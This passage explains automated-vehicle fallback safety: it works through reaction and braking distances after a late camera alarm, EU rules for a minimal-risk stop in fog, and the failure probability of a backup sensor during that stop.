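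A late alarm leaves far less time to react. A car travelling at 30 metres a second cannot stop for a stationary lorry that its cameras first detect at 60 metres. If the monitor needs 0.8 seconds to rule out a false alarm, the lorry is 36 metres away when the warning sounds, and a driver who takes 2 seconds to react will hit it at full speed. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the warning sounds, it hits the lorry at about 20 metres a second, with 44% of its original kinetic energy. A system that detects a serious loss of vision should therefore start slowing the car while it alerts the driver to take over.

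As a last resort, the vehicle stops. EU rules require it to stop in the safest possible place and to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared, although it may brake harder after a severe failure. At that rate, stopping from 30 metres per second takes 7.5 seconds and about 112 metres. Stopping in a motorway lane in fog is dangerous, but to reach the hard shoulder the vehicle must detect the lane markings and the traffic behind it. Once stopped, it may set off again only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone, so it could stay there for hours in persistent fog.

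A backup sensor can be useful even if it is not good enough for a whole journey, because it may only have to guide the car until it stops. If the backup fails on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails during a 7.5-second stop is about one in five million, provided that whatever disabled the main sensor did not also disable the backup.
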